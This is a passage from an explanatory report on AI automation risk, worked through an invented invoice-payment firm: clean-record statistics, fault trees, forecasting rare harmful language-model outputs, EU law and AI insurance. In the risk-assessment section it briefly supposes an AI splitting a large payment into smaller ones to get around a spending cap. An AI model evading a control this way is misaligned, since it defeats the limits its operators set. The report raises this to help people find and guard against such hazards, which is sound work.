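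*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and advises readers of a trial with no reported harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to invoices. If the firm's audits find only half of faults, the bound after ten years with no detected faults is 52% instead of 26%.

Counting invoices instead of years doesn't help. In ten years the software pays a million invoices, so by the rule of three the chance of a fault starting on any one invoice is at most 3 in a million. But with 100,000 invoices a year, that again allows a yearly chance of about 26%. Records from other firms could help, since 15 firms with ten quiet years each have 150 quiet years between them. But if all 15 receive the same software updates, they would tend to have the fault together, and their joint record may be little more informative than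 one firm's ten years.

Some targets are so demanding that no realistic record could confirm them. Zhao and colleagues mention one death per 10 billion miles as a possible target for self-driving cars. Confirming that rate would take about 30 billion miles without a death, more than 100 times the distance Waymo's taxis have driven.

### When the system changes

These bounds assume the chance of a fault stays the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, new data and new tools as changes that can each invalidate earlier safety evidence. If the invoice firm made a major update every year and counted only the time since the latest one, it would never have more than a year of evidence. A year without a fault gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost uninformative.

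Zhao and colleagues suggest that the failure rate might be treated as constant anyway, because a simple, conventional safety system may keep the overall rate low and stable while the AI behind it changes. They call this a first approximation, because an updated AI may fail in ways the safety system was not built to handle. A daily cap on payments to unfamiliar accounts could serve a similar purpose for the invoice firm, and evidence that the cap works would remain useful after most updates.

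Throwing away all the earlier evidence would also be wasteful if little has changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to give it partial weight when a self-driving car moves to new conditions. Assessors state how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse than the old. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the car's safety that fits this belief, their other stated beliefs and the driving record. In the paper's example, assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Updates are probably harder, because the people who release one nearly always believe it is no worse than the last version, as Knight Capital presumably did.

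A firm can also combine its record with what its engineers believed beforehand. Suppose they were 80% confident that the yearly chance of a fault was at most 2%, and had no firmer view than that. The method of Zhao and colleagues assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with this statement. To find how confident the firm can be that the chance is below 5%, it places the 80% at exactly 2% and the remaining 20% at 5%:

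(0.8 × 0.98^10) ÷ (0.8 × 0.98^10 + 0.2 × 0.95^10) = 84.5%

Ten quiet years raise the firm's confidence from 80% to 84.5%. Reaching 95% would take 51 years.

### Multiplying through a scenario

Because clean records are weak evidence, engineers also estimate the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. A *fault tree* starts with the event and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. The probabilities of unlikely failures roughly add when any one of them is enough to cause the event, and multiply when several must happen together.

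For the wrong-field fault, suppose the firm updates its software four times a year, 5% of updates contain a serious error, and testing misses 10% of those errors. The yearly chance of a fault is then about 4 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 2%. These inputs are invented, and a real firm would be unsure of its own. If between 2% and 10% of updates contain a serious error, and testing misses between 5% and 20% of those errors, the yearly chance could be anywhere from 0.4% to 8%. The tree also omits any cause that nobody thought of when building it.

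In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) applies a related method to a tank that separates gas from liquid and could explode if the pressure rose too high. Four safeguards protect the tank, and two of them are human actions.

| Safeguard | Assumed chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control | 1 in 100 |
| Operator's response to an alarm | 1 in 10 |
| Automatic safety shutdown | 1 in 100 |
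| Manual shutdown | 1 in 100 |

Wen assumes that something is always disturbing the pressure, so an accident happens if all four safeguards fail. Multiplying their failure probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million. Nobody could confirm this by observation, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million trials without an accident.

The multiplication also treats the safeguards as independent. Suppose instead that a power failure can disable both automatic systems at once, with an invented probability of 1 in 1,000. Each system still fails 1 time in 100 overall, but a tenth of those failures are now due to the power failure. The chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 925, and the chance of an accident becomes about 1 in 925,000, almost 11 times the original figure. More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the power failure, so giving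 one system its own power supply would reduce it far more than improving either system in other ways.

A cause that disabled all four safeguards would matter even more. If its probability were 1 in 10,000 (also an invented figure), an accident would be about a thousand times as likely as simple multiplication implies, however good the individual safeguards were.

Wen also analyses the tank with a network model in which failures can depend on one another. The estimated chance of an accident is 7.6 in a million with the most favourable inputs and 110 in a million with the least favourable. These estimates are 76 and 1,100 times the simple product. The network also uses different failure probabilities, so dependence may explain only part of the difference.

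Mistakes in the inputs can be just as serious. Wen calculates a fault tree for the same tank without human safeguards and gets a failure probability of 0.0815% a year. This seems to be wrong, because the figures listed as each component's chance of failing within a year match its chance of getting through the year without failing. The control valve has the highest failure rate, at 1,500 per million hours, or about 13 failures a year on average, but the lowest listed chance of failing within a year, about 2 in a million. Mistakes like this are easy to miss because nobody has enough experience of such rare events to notice that the answer looks odd.

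### Drills and near misses

A firm can run a drill to find out how it would respond to a rare fault, even though it can't observe the fault's yearly chance. For example, someone outside the payments team can change the account numbers on a batch of invoices and measure how long it takes for somebody to halt the software. A separate control keeps the money from leaving during the drill.

The formula for clean records applies here too. If staff halt each of ten planted faults within a day, the firm can be 95% confident only that they would miss that deadline for fewer than 26% of such faults. Getting the figure below 5% takes 59 successful drills. A firm can't wait 149 years for a long enough clean record, but it could run 59 drills in a couple of years.

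The firm should keep the longest detection times as well as the average, since one slow response can account for most of the loss.

Drills don't show how often real faults occur. Staff may also be more alert when they expect a drill, and a drill can only include faults that somebody thought of. Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX had a similar weakness because they left out the alarms. A realistic drill for the invoice firm would include the disruption a real fault might cause, such as a full review queue.

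Near misses, such as a batch of wrong payments that someone stops just before release, happen more often than large losses, so a firm can count them sooner. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for safety evaluations of robots that change over time to include near misses, missed failures and delays in stepping in. But the number of near misses can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. In Wen's network, a plant with the least favourable inputs is about a third more likely to have a near miss than one with the most favourable (3.2% against 2.4%), but 14 times as likely to have an accident.

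Similarly, Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. Takeovers might become less frequent because the car is improving or because drivers are paying less attention.

### Extrapolating from tests

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, can sometimes predict failures that never occurred in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to study how often language models give dangerous information or choose harmful actions. A model that refuses a request almost every time may still have a tiny probability of complying, and this probability differs from request to request. Even if a test of 1,000 requests produces no harmful answer, researchers can use the highest of these probabilities to estimate how the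 risk grows with the number of requests.

Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

It fits the constants C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose, for example, that one request in 100 has a probability above 10^−8 of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−6. The tenfold increase in requests shrinks the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The formula predicts that each further tenfold increase will also shrink it by a quarter, giving 10^−4.5 for one request in 10,000 and about 10^−3.4 for one in 100,000.

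Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of misuse tests, the method underestimated the value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results. This is impressive for events that had not appeared in the test, but a tenfold error would still be large for a firm setting money aside for losses.

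The forecasts come without uncertainty ranges, and they can change with the particular requests in the test. Jones and colleagues tried the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and assumed that people would keep making the same kinds of request. That assumption may be fragile. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

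This approach suits failures that the tested system already produces at a low rate. The invoice firm might use it for rare misreadings of unusual invoices. It would not work for the wrong-field fault, which does not exist until an update introduces it.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Probabilistic risk assessment* combines many of these methods. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use it to identify sequences of events that could lead to disaster and estimate how likely and severe each would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI requires a different version. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, new releases and further training keep changing how it behaves, and it may fail in ways that nobody included in the fault tree.

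Their version therefore starts from the characteristics of the whole system. Assessors consider what the AI can do, what it knows, what it has access to and whom it could affect. They imagine each of these in turn at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and ask what new harms would become possible. They look for harm that comes from competence as well as from error. The invoice firm's AI could read the wrong field, for example, but it could also competently split a large payment into small ones to get around a cap.

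Assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

A broad range for the chance of a fault is good enough if the same arrangement is cheapest on average throughout it. In the invoice example, the cheapest arrangement changes at a yearly fault chance of about 1.6% and again at about 6.7%. A range of 0.1% to 1% is therefore enough to identify it, but a range of 1% to 10% is not, because it includes both of those points.

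Where data are missing, the choice of band depends on judgement. Structured expert judgement tries to make that judgement more reliable. Experts give their estimates separately, usually as ranges, and an organiser tests them on questions with known answers before combining the results. The test can reveal who is overconfident. But experts who do well on it may do no better than others at estimating events that nobody has seen, and experts with similar training may overlook the same things.

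The result also depends on how the organiser combines the estimates. If three experts put the yearly chance of a fault at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7% and the middle estimate is 1%. Under full automation, using the average instead of the middle estimate raises the expected loss by $540,000 a year.

### Ranges in the invoice example

The invoice firm can use a low and a high value for each uncertain input instead of a single best guess. In the table, the yearly chance of a fault, 0.4% to 8%, comes from the fault tree. The ranges for detection time are invented, but a real firm could base them on drills.

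| Invented example | Human-only | AI-assisted | Partly autonomous | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time, working days | 3–10 | 1–5 | 5–20 | 5–20 |
| Loss in a bad year | $1.6m–$3.0m | $2.6m–$10.6m | $4.1m–$14.9m | $10.4m–$40.4m |
| Average yearly cost, with processing | $1.60m–$1.76m | $1.01m–$1.80m | $0.66m–$1.80m | $0.49m–$3.65m |

Full automation could have the lowest average cost of any arrangement, or by far the highest. The cost is highest when the chance of a fault is high and detection is slow. This combination may be more plausible than it looks, because a fault subtle enough to get through testing may also take longer to notice.

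If the firm needs a single expected cost, it should average over the possible chances of a fault instead of choosing the middle one. If it considers 0.4%, 2% and 8% equally likely, the average is about 3.5%. With the original detection times, using this average raises the expected cost of full automation from $850,000 to $1.14 million a year, which exceeds the AI-assisted arrangement's $1.07 million.

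Overlapping ranges don't make it impossible to rank two arrangements, because some of the uncertainty affects both in the same way. If the partly autonomous and fully automated firms have the same chance of a fault and would notice it equally quickly, full automation is cheaper on average only when:

Yearly chance of a fault × detection time in days < 0.156

This means less than one day of undetected fault every 6.4 years, on average. The original inputs give 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 days a year, so the partly autonomous arrangement is cheaper. But the firm can't yet be sure, because the ranges in the table allow anything from 0.02 to 1.6. If drills showed that noticing a fault would take at least 40 days, the partly autonomous arrangement would be cheaper on average even at the lowest chance of a fault. If they showed that it would always take less than two days, full automation would be cheaper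 on average even at the highest chance.

The ranking in a bad year depends much less on these inputs. If detection times are equal, full automation loses more than the partly autonomous arrangement at every value in the table, because the fault misdirects $2 million a day instead of $720,000.

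## Choosing when the average and the worst case disagree

With the invoice firm's original figures, the partly autonomous arrangement costs the least on average, at $794,000 a year, but loses $7.7 million in a bad year. The AI-assisted arrangement costs $246,000 a year more on average and loses $2.6 million in a bad year. The choice depends partly on how much it is worth paying to make a bad year less severe, so better estimates alone can't settle it.

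### Options the law removes

A firm should first rule out any arrangement it can't lawfully use. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, including contractual necessity and the person's explicit consent. A firm relying on either exception must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

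Unless an exception applies, Article 22 bars a lender from fully automating its decisions or letting AI alone refuse some applicants. Adding a human approver may not be enough, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. A draft compromise among member states appeared to drop that change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the wider package. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree their own position. The existing Article 22 therefore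 still applies.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so having someone on the loop may satisfy it. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

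The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The delay covers most high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Article 14 is in that chapter. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems include AI used in employment and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. The delay doesn't apply to the GDPR, so a lender can't wait until December 2027 to consider human involvement.

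Neither article would normally remove an option for the invoice firm, because paying a company's invoice is not a significant decision about a person.

### The case for minimising average cost

An organisation that always chooses the option with the lowest average cost is *risk-neutral*. The argument for this is that good and bad luck largely cancel out across an organisation's many choices, so paying extra to avoid variation just raises its total costs. In a related argument about public investment, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed in 1970 that a government can largely ignore a project's risk if it spreads the risk over enough taxpayers and the project's returns are unrelated to the rest of their income.

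For a firm, the argument needs four premises. The first is that any one loss is small compared with what the firm has. A firm bankrupted by a large loss can't collect later savings, and one that survives may have to cancel useful projects or borrow on bad terms.

The declining value of money changes the choice only when a possible loss is quite large. Economists often represent this decline by the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad however much one starts with. If the invoice firm has $25 million and values it this way, the partly autonomous arrangement would be as bad as a guaranteed cost of $820,000 a year, only slightly above its average of $794,000. The equivalent cost of the AI-assisted arrangement would stay at about $1.04 million. For full automation it would rise from $850,000 to $1.26 million, because a bad year would take more than four-fifths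 of the firm's wealth. The firm would still choose the partly autonomous arrangement. But a firm with $25 million in buildings and $5 million in cash might be unable to pay its bills after losing $7.7 million, so it should compare the loss with the money it can raise in time.

The second premise is that losses are independent across activities. A company with 100 unrelated processes, each with a 2% yearly chance of a fault, would average two faults a year and have six or more in fewer than two years out of 100, so it could budget for them. The invoice firm has one such process and would wait an average of 50 years for a fault, so its losses may not average out during any manager's career. The larger company would lose most of this protection if all 100 processes used the same software. It could use different software for some processes, or remain risk-neutral about independent losses and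 set aside money for the shared ones.

The third premise is that the firm bears its own losses. Suppose the owners can lose at most $10 million, because creditors would bear the rest if the firm failed. The average cost of full automation to the owners is then 0.98 × $450,000 + 0.02 × $10 million = $641,000 a year. That is less than the $794,000 for the partly autonomous arrangement, so the owners would prefer full automation. Its average cost to everyone is still $850,000, but creditors bear $209,000 of it. Patients, borrowers and unpaid suppliers can also bear losses that don't appear in the firm's accounts. A defender of risk neutrality could reply that the firm should include these losses in the average. If the firm does, the average accounts for the money, but it doesn't show whether the people at risk agreed to it or will receive any of the savings.

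The last premise is that the estimates are reliable. The firm has little evidence for its 2% chance of a fault. And if its cost estimates are too high for some options and too low for others, the option with the lowest estimate is more likely to be one whose cost it has underestimated. The usual reply is that the firm should average over its uncertainty, as it did when it treated fault chances of 0.4%, 2% and 8% as equally likely. Looking at the worst case doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the firm still has to estimate the detection time.

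All four premises fit the invoice firm's routine errors. Each error costs $500, the errors are independent, the firm pays for them, and it can measure them within weeks. The premises fit systematic faults much less well, so the firm could reasonably minimise the average cost of routine errors and apply a stricter rule to systematic faults.

### Four rules and the invoice firm

The table applies four rules to the invoice firm. Under the first, the firm chooses the arrangement with the lowest average cost, including processing. Two others work the same way but consider only arrangements whose bad-year loss is within a limit. The remaining rule requires the firm to hold capital equal to its bad-year loss and adds 10% of that capital to its yearly cost, to account for what the firm could have earned by using the money elsewhere.

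| Invented example | Human-only | AI-assisted | Partly autonomous | Fully automated | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $1.62m | $1.04m | $0.794m | $0.85m | Partly autonomous |
| Bad-year loss no more than $5m | Yes ($2.0m) | Yes ($2.6m) | No ($7.7m) | No ($20.4m) | AI-assisted |
| Bad-year loss no more than $10m | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly autonomous |
| Average yearly cost plus 10% of bad-year loss | $1.82m | $1.30m | $1.56m | $2.89m | AI-assisted |

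A limit is easy to state and enforce, but a small change to it can alter the decision. Raising it from $7.6 million to $7.8 million would move the firm to the partly autonomous arrangement and save $246,000 a year. Like the probability of ruin, a limit doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds it. It is also only as reliable as the scenario used to estimate the loss. If approvers took five days to notice the fault, the AI-assisted arrangement would lose $10.6 million in a bad year and exceed both limits. Under the $5 million limit, the firm would then have to use people alone, at an average cost of $1.62 million.

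The capital charge has no sudden cut-off. The AI-assisted arrangement costs $246,000 a year more than the partly autonomous one but needs $5.1 million less capital, so it is worthwhile if capital costs more than about 4.8% a year. The human-only arrangement would become the cheapest only if capital cost about 97% a year.

The amount of capital matters as much as the rate charged on it. If the firm held enough capital to cover its 95% expected shortfall instead of its bad-year loss, the partly autonomous arrangement would cost $1.13 million and the AI-assisted one $1.18 million. The AI-assisted arrangement would then be cheaper only if the charge exceeded about 12.4%. But the partly autonomous firm would hold only $3.38 million, less than half of what it would lose in a bad year. A firm that wants to survive that year without outside help should base the charge on the full bad-year loss.

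Capital can also determine how much an AI may do. Chen's system prices an agent's actions against a reserve. Across four test settings, including database changes and customer refunds, the reserve needed to release half of the agent's authority varied by a factor of 22. By default, a refund above a fixed cap goes to a person for approval unless the reserve can cover it. Chen doesn't let the cap rise with the reserve, because a well-funded agent could then treat large refunds as small ones.

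### Efficient options

A firm can eliminate some options without deciding how much weight to give the worst case. An option is *efficient* if no other option improves on its average cost or bad-year loss without worsening the other. Full automation is inefficient here because the partly autonomous arrangement has a lower average cost and a smaller bad-year loss. The other three options are efficient, since switching between any two of them improves one figure and worsens the other.

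Full automation would become efficient again if the chance of a fault were low enough to make it the cheapest option on average. A firm with rough estimates should therefore not discard an option that is only slightly inefficient.

The firm should also consider arrangements beyond the original four. Suppose it adds the $20,000 daily cap on payments to unfamiliar accounts to the partly autonomous arrangement, which limits the loss from the wrong-field fault to $200,000. The average cost would be $654,000 plus the cost of running the cap, and the loss in a bad year would be $700,000. If the cap cost less than $140,000 a year, this arrangement would be better than all four on both figures, so the firm would no longer have to choose between a lower average cost and a smaller worst-case loss. It would still need another control for faults that cause payments to familiar accounts.

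### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British health and safety law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard safety engineers call *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also treats some risks as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, however much it would cost to reduce them.

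The test doesn't apply to misdirected payments, but a firm could borrow it. Cutting detection time from ten days to one would reduce the partly autonomous firm's average fault loss by 0.02 × $6.48 million, or about $130,000 a year. A risk-neutral firm would pay up to that amount for the improvement. If the firm instead considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it was more than three times the benefit, it would pay up to about $389,000 a year. The factor of three is invented, as the law sets no single number.

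Moving to the AI-assisted arrangement would reduce the average fault loss by $104,000 a year but raise the firm's other costs by $350,000, about 3.4 times as much. If ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) required precautions costing up to three times their benefit, the firm could stay partly autonomous, but if the factor were ten, it would have to move. ALARP therefore favours precautions more than minimising average cost does, but it can still permit a large loss that is unlikely enough, unless a separate limit on unacceptable risks rules it out.

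### How insurers price the average and the tail

Instead of holding capital, a firm could pay an insurer to cover its losses. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a premium that charges for the average and the tail separately:

Premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × 95% expected shortfall

Here θ is a markup on the expected loss, and λ is the charge for each dollar of expected shortfall. The table applies this formula to the invoice firm's systematic fault, with invented values of 20% for θ and 5% for λ. It assumes the insurer pays the whole loss from the fault.

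| Invented example, per year | Human-only | AI-assisted | Partly autonomous | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the fault | $20,000 | $40,000 | $144,000 | $400,000 |
| 95% expected shortfall from the fault | $400,000 | $800,000 | $2.88m | $8m |
| Premium | $44,000 | $88,000 | $317,000 | $880,000 |
| Other costs plus premium | $1.64m | $1.09m | $0.97m | $1.33m |

At these prices, the partly autonomous firm pays $173,000 a year more for insurance than it would lose to faults on average. Holding $7.7 million in capital instead, at a 10% charge, would cost $770,000. Insurance is therefore cheaper, and the partly autonomous arrangement remains the best choice. Premiums here are 2.2 times the expected loss; if they were more than about 3.4 times, the AI-assisted arrangement would be cheaper.

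Other proposals also charge separately for extreme losses. A simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) sets the premium by adding the expected loss, a charge for losses under stress and the insurer's expenses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability of an incident by its severity and the amount of AI use, then adjust for the system's design, the industry and the risk that many clients will claim at once. They suggest that underwriters ask whether an AI recommends actions or carries them out, and how much human oversight it has. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, so a firm with effective controls might hope for a substantial discount.

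Insurance moves a loss to someone else without reducing it. In a test on 1,000 records of AI agents doing coding tasks, Xu and colleagues found that stepping in before risky actions reduced expected shortfall by 72%. They calculated the losses with their own rules because AI agents do not yet have a history of settled claims. The result is therefore better evidence of how such controls could work than of how much money they would save.

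### When many clients share one model

Insurance can be cheaper than holding capital because an insurer expects only some of its clients to claim in any year. Suppose it covers 1,000 partly autonomous firms, each with a 2% yearly chance of losing $7.2 million to a fault. The insurer would pay an average of 20 claims a year, or $144 million. If the faults are independent, it would pay more than 31 claims, or $223 million, in fewer than one year out of 100.

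If all the firms use the same AI model and a faulty update reaches them together, the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $7.2 billion in the other. The average is still $144 million, but one bad year costs almost 23 years of premiums. Xu and colleagues show that, as the number of clients grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

q(1 − q) × (average claim in a shared failure − average claim otherwise)²

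Here q is the chance of a shared failure, which is 2% in the example. The average claim per client is either $7.2 million or nothing, so its standard deviation stays at about $1 million however many clients the insurer adds. If failures were independent across 1,000 clients, it would be about $32,000.

To be sure of paying every claim, the insurer would need $7.2 billion in capital. A 10% annual charge on that capital would add $720,000 per client to the $144,000 average loss. With insurance, the partly autonomous firm's total cost would be about $1.51 million a year, compared with $1.24 million for an AI-assisted firm insured in the same way. Each firm would pay about as much for the insurer's capital as for holding its own, so pooling would no longer save money.

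Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list six conditions for insuring a risk, including that losses are independent and the premium is affordable. A failure shared by many clients can violate both. The researchers consider dependence on a few AI models the clearest new problem for insurers, and most of the other AI risks they examined resemble ones that insurers already cover or exclude.

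In the real market, faults are partly shared. Trout and colleagues report that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use through APIs. But each company offers several models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another supplier. A backup helps if a model stops working, but may not if the model is confidently wrong and nobody switches. Trout and colleagues think the risk of simultaneous claims is low or manageable now, but expect it to grow quickly. Some of them work for companies that sell or arrange insurance, which may make them optimistic that the market can solve the problem.

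Insurers also have little evidence for pricing a shared failure. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) suggests using similar events, such as cloud outages, to estimate how strongly losses would cluster, because there are no suitable records of AI catastrophes. An insurer that is unsure whether the chance of a shared failure is 0.4% or 8% will probably charge as if it were close to 8%, or refuse to cover it.

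### What insurers exclude

For now, insurers limit this risk mostly by setting low maximum payouts and excluding some losses. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for AI errors, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That would be ample for the invoice firm if the policy covered its fault. But Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying AI model until they can price them, which would remove protection against some of the faults most likely to affect many firms at once.

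Many older policies never mention AI and may cover it by default. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each one removes:

| ISO form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
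|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

More insurers have asked US state regulators for permission to use these forms, but as of July 2026 it was unclear how many would adopt them. The forms concern harm to other people, so they would matter more to a hospital than to a firm that misdirects its own money.

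The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. It applies to claims arising from any use of AI "by any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. It could exclude a claim even when a person approved the AI's recommendation.

Under other policies, whether the insurer pays might depend on a human check. In an example from the same article, an AI tool adds a false note to a patient's record. If a doctor reads the note and misses the mistake, this is an ordinary malpractice claim, which professional liability insurance should cover unless the policy excludes AI. If the note automatically triggers a prescription, it is less clear that the policy applies. A firm moving from AI-assisted to autonomous decisions should therefore check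 with its insurer beforehand, since it could lose its cover just as its possible losses grow.

*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far. The lack of claims is weak evidence that the risk is small, just as the invoice firm can infer little about its fault from ten years without an incident. But Doyle is right to object to vague wording, because AI is now part of so much ordinary software that insurers and clients could disagree about whether it caused a loss.

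Some new insurance policies cover AI explicitly. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell plans to offer one to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. It is meant to cover AI that exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output, and it may cover the cost of misdirected transactions. This is close to what the invoice firm needs, but the maximum payout would matter as much as the wording. A policy that paid up to $5 million would leave the partly autonomous firm with $2.2 million of its fault loss and the fully automated firm with $15 million.

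## Showing the gap to those who decide

The people who choose between these arrangements may be directors or budget holders who haven't done the calculations, so they depend on an analyst to show them both the average loss and the loss in a bad year. *Architecture Comparator*, an experimental web tool with no named author, is meant to show both for four arrangements much like the invoice firm's. The first two rows of the table are the tool's default figures, and the other two follow from them.

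| | Human only | AI assist | Autonomous AI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk per month | $72 | $79 | $151 | $602 |
| Worst case | $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,800 | $8,000 |
| Gap between them | $1,928 | $2,421 | $4,649 | $7,398 |
| Worst case ÷ expected risk | 28 | 32 | 32 | 13 |

According to the tool's notes, a wide gap between the two figures indicates high tail risk. Full automation has the widest gap in dollars but the smallest ratio, so it would rank as having the highest tail risk by the first measure and the lowest by the second.

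Neither version can work, because neither gives the probability of the worst case. Suppose one system loses $8,000 in 7.5% of months and nothing in the others. Another loses $600 in almost every month and $8,000 about once in 308 years. Both have an expected loss of about $600 a month and a worst case of $8,000, but the first reaches that worst case about every 13 months.

The average and worst-case losses together limit how often the worst case can happen. If full automation lost $8,000 in more than 7.5% of months, those months alone would push its average above $602. For the other arrangements, the limit is between 3.1% and 3.6% of months. Full automation's small ratio of worst-case to average loss is therefore not evidence that it is safe, because it means the worst case could happen more often.

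The tool defines the worst case as the maximum possible damage if everything fails. For the invoice firm, that is $500 million under every arrangement. The AI-assisted arrangement would then have the widest gap, but only because it has the lowest expected loss.

The tool also miscalculates the effect of safeguards. It estimates that three safeguards, each 85% effective, leave 0.85³ = 61% of the risk. But if each independently stops 85% of harms, each lets through 15%, and all three together let through 0.15³ = 0.3%. *Quick Reference*, a page on the same website, gives the correct formula, which multiplies the original risk by one minus each catch rate. For a risk of $10,000 a month, the tool's method leaves $6,141, while the correct formula leaves $34. Real safeguards often miss the same things, so the true figure would probably be higher. At THERP's "high" level of dependence, it would be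 about $496.

### An ordinary year, a bad year and the average

A simple improvement is to show the loss in an ordinary year, the loss in a bad year and the chance of each.

| Invented example, one year | Chance | Human-only | AI-assisted | Partly autonomous | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in an ordinary year | 98% | $1.0m | $0.6m | $0.5m | $0.4m |
| Loss in a bad year | 2% | $2.0m | $2.6m | $7.7m | $20.4m |
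| Average over many years | – | $1.02m | $0.64m | $0.644m | $0.8m |

The ordinary year needs its own row because directors may otherwise take the average as a forecast for next year. AIR Worldwide (2013), which models losses from natural catastrophes, gives an example of ten simulated years with hurricane losses averaging $36 million. Losses were below the average in seven of those years, including two with no losses. The invoice firm's losses are more lopsided, with 98 years in 100 below the average. Under full automation, its average loss is twice the loss in an ordinary year and about a twenty-fifth of the loss in a bad one.

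### Loss exceedance curves

The table works because the example has only two kinds of year. Real losses come in many sizes, and a *loss exceedance curve* can show all of them by plotting the yearly chance of losing more than each amount.

Verisk's *Exceedance probability curve*, part of the documentation for its insurance software, explains how to build such a curve from a simulation. The analyst ranks the simulated losses from largest to smallest and divides each rank by the number of years simulated, which gives the yearly chance of a loss at least that large. In a simulation of 10,000 years, that chance is 0.01% for the largest loss, 0.02% for the second largest, and so on. About 200 of those years would include a fault at the fully automated invoice firm, so the 200th largest loss, with a chance of 2%, would be about $20.4 million.

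Insurers have long used such curves. In *AIR’s 2013 Global Exceedance Probability Curve* (2013), AIR Worldwide estimated that insured catastrophe losses worldwide averaged $67.4 billion a year, with a 1% chance each year of losses above $219.4 billion and a 0.4% chance of losses above $289.1 billion. The curve shows how likely each large loss is, which *Architecture Comparator* doesn't do for its worst cases.

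For a board, a few points from the curve may be enough.

| Invented example: chance of losing more than this in a year | Human-only | AI-assisted | Partly autonomous | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.45 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
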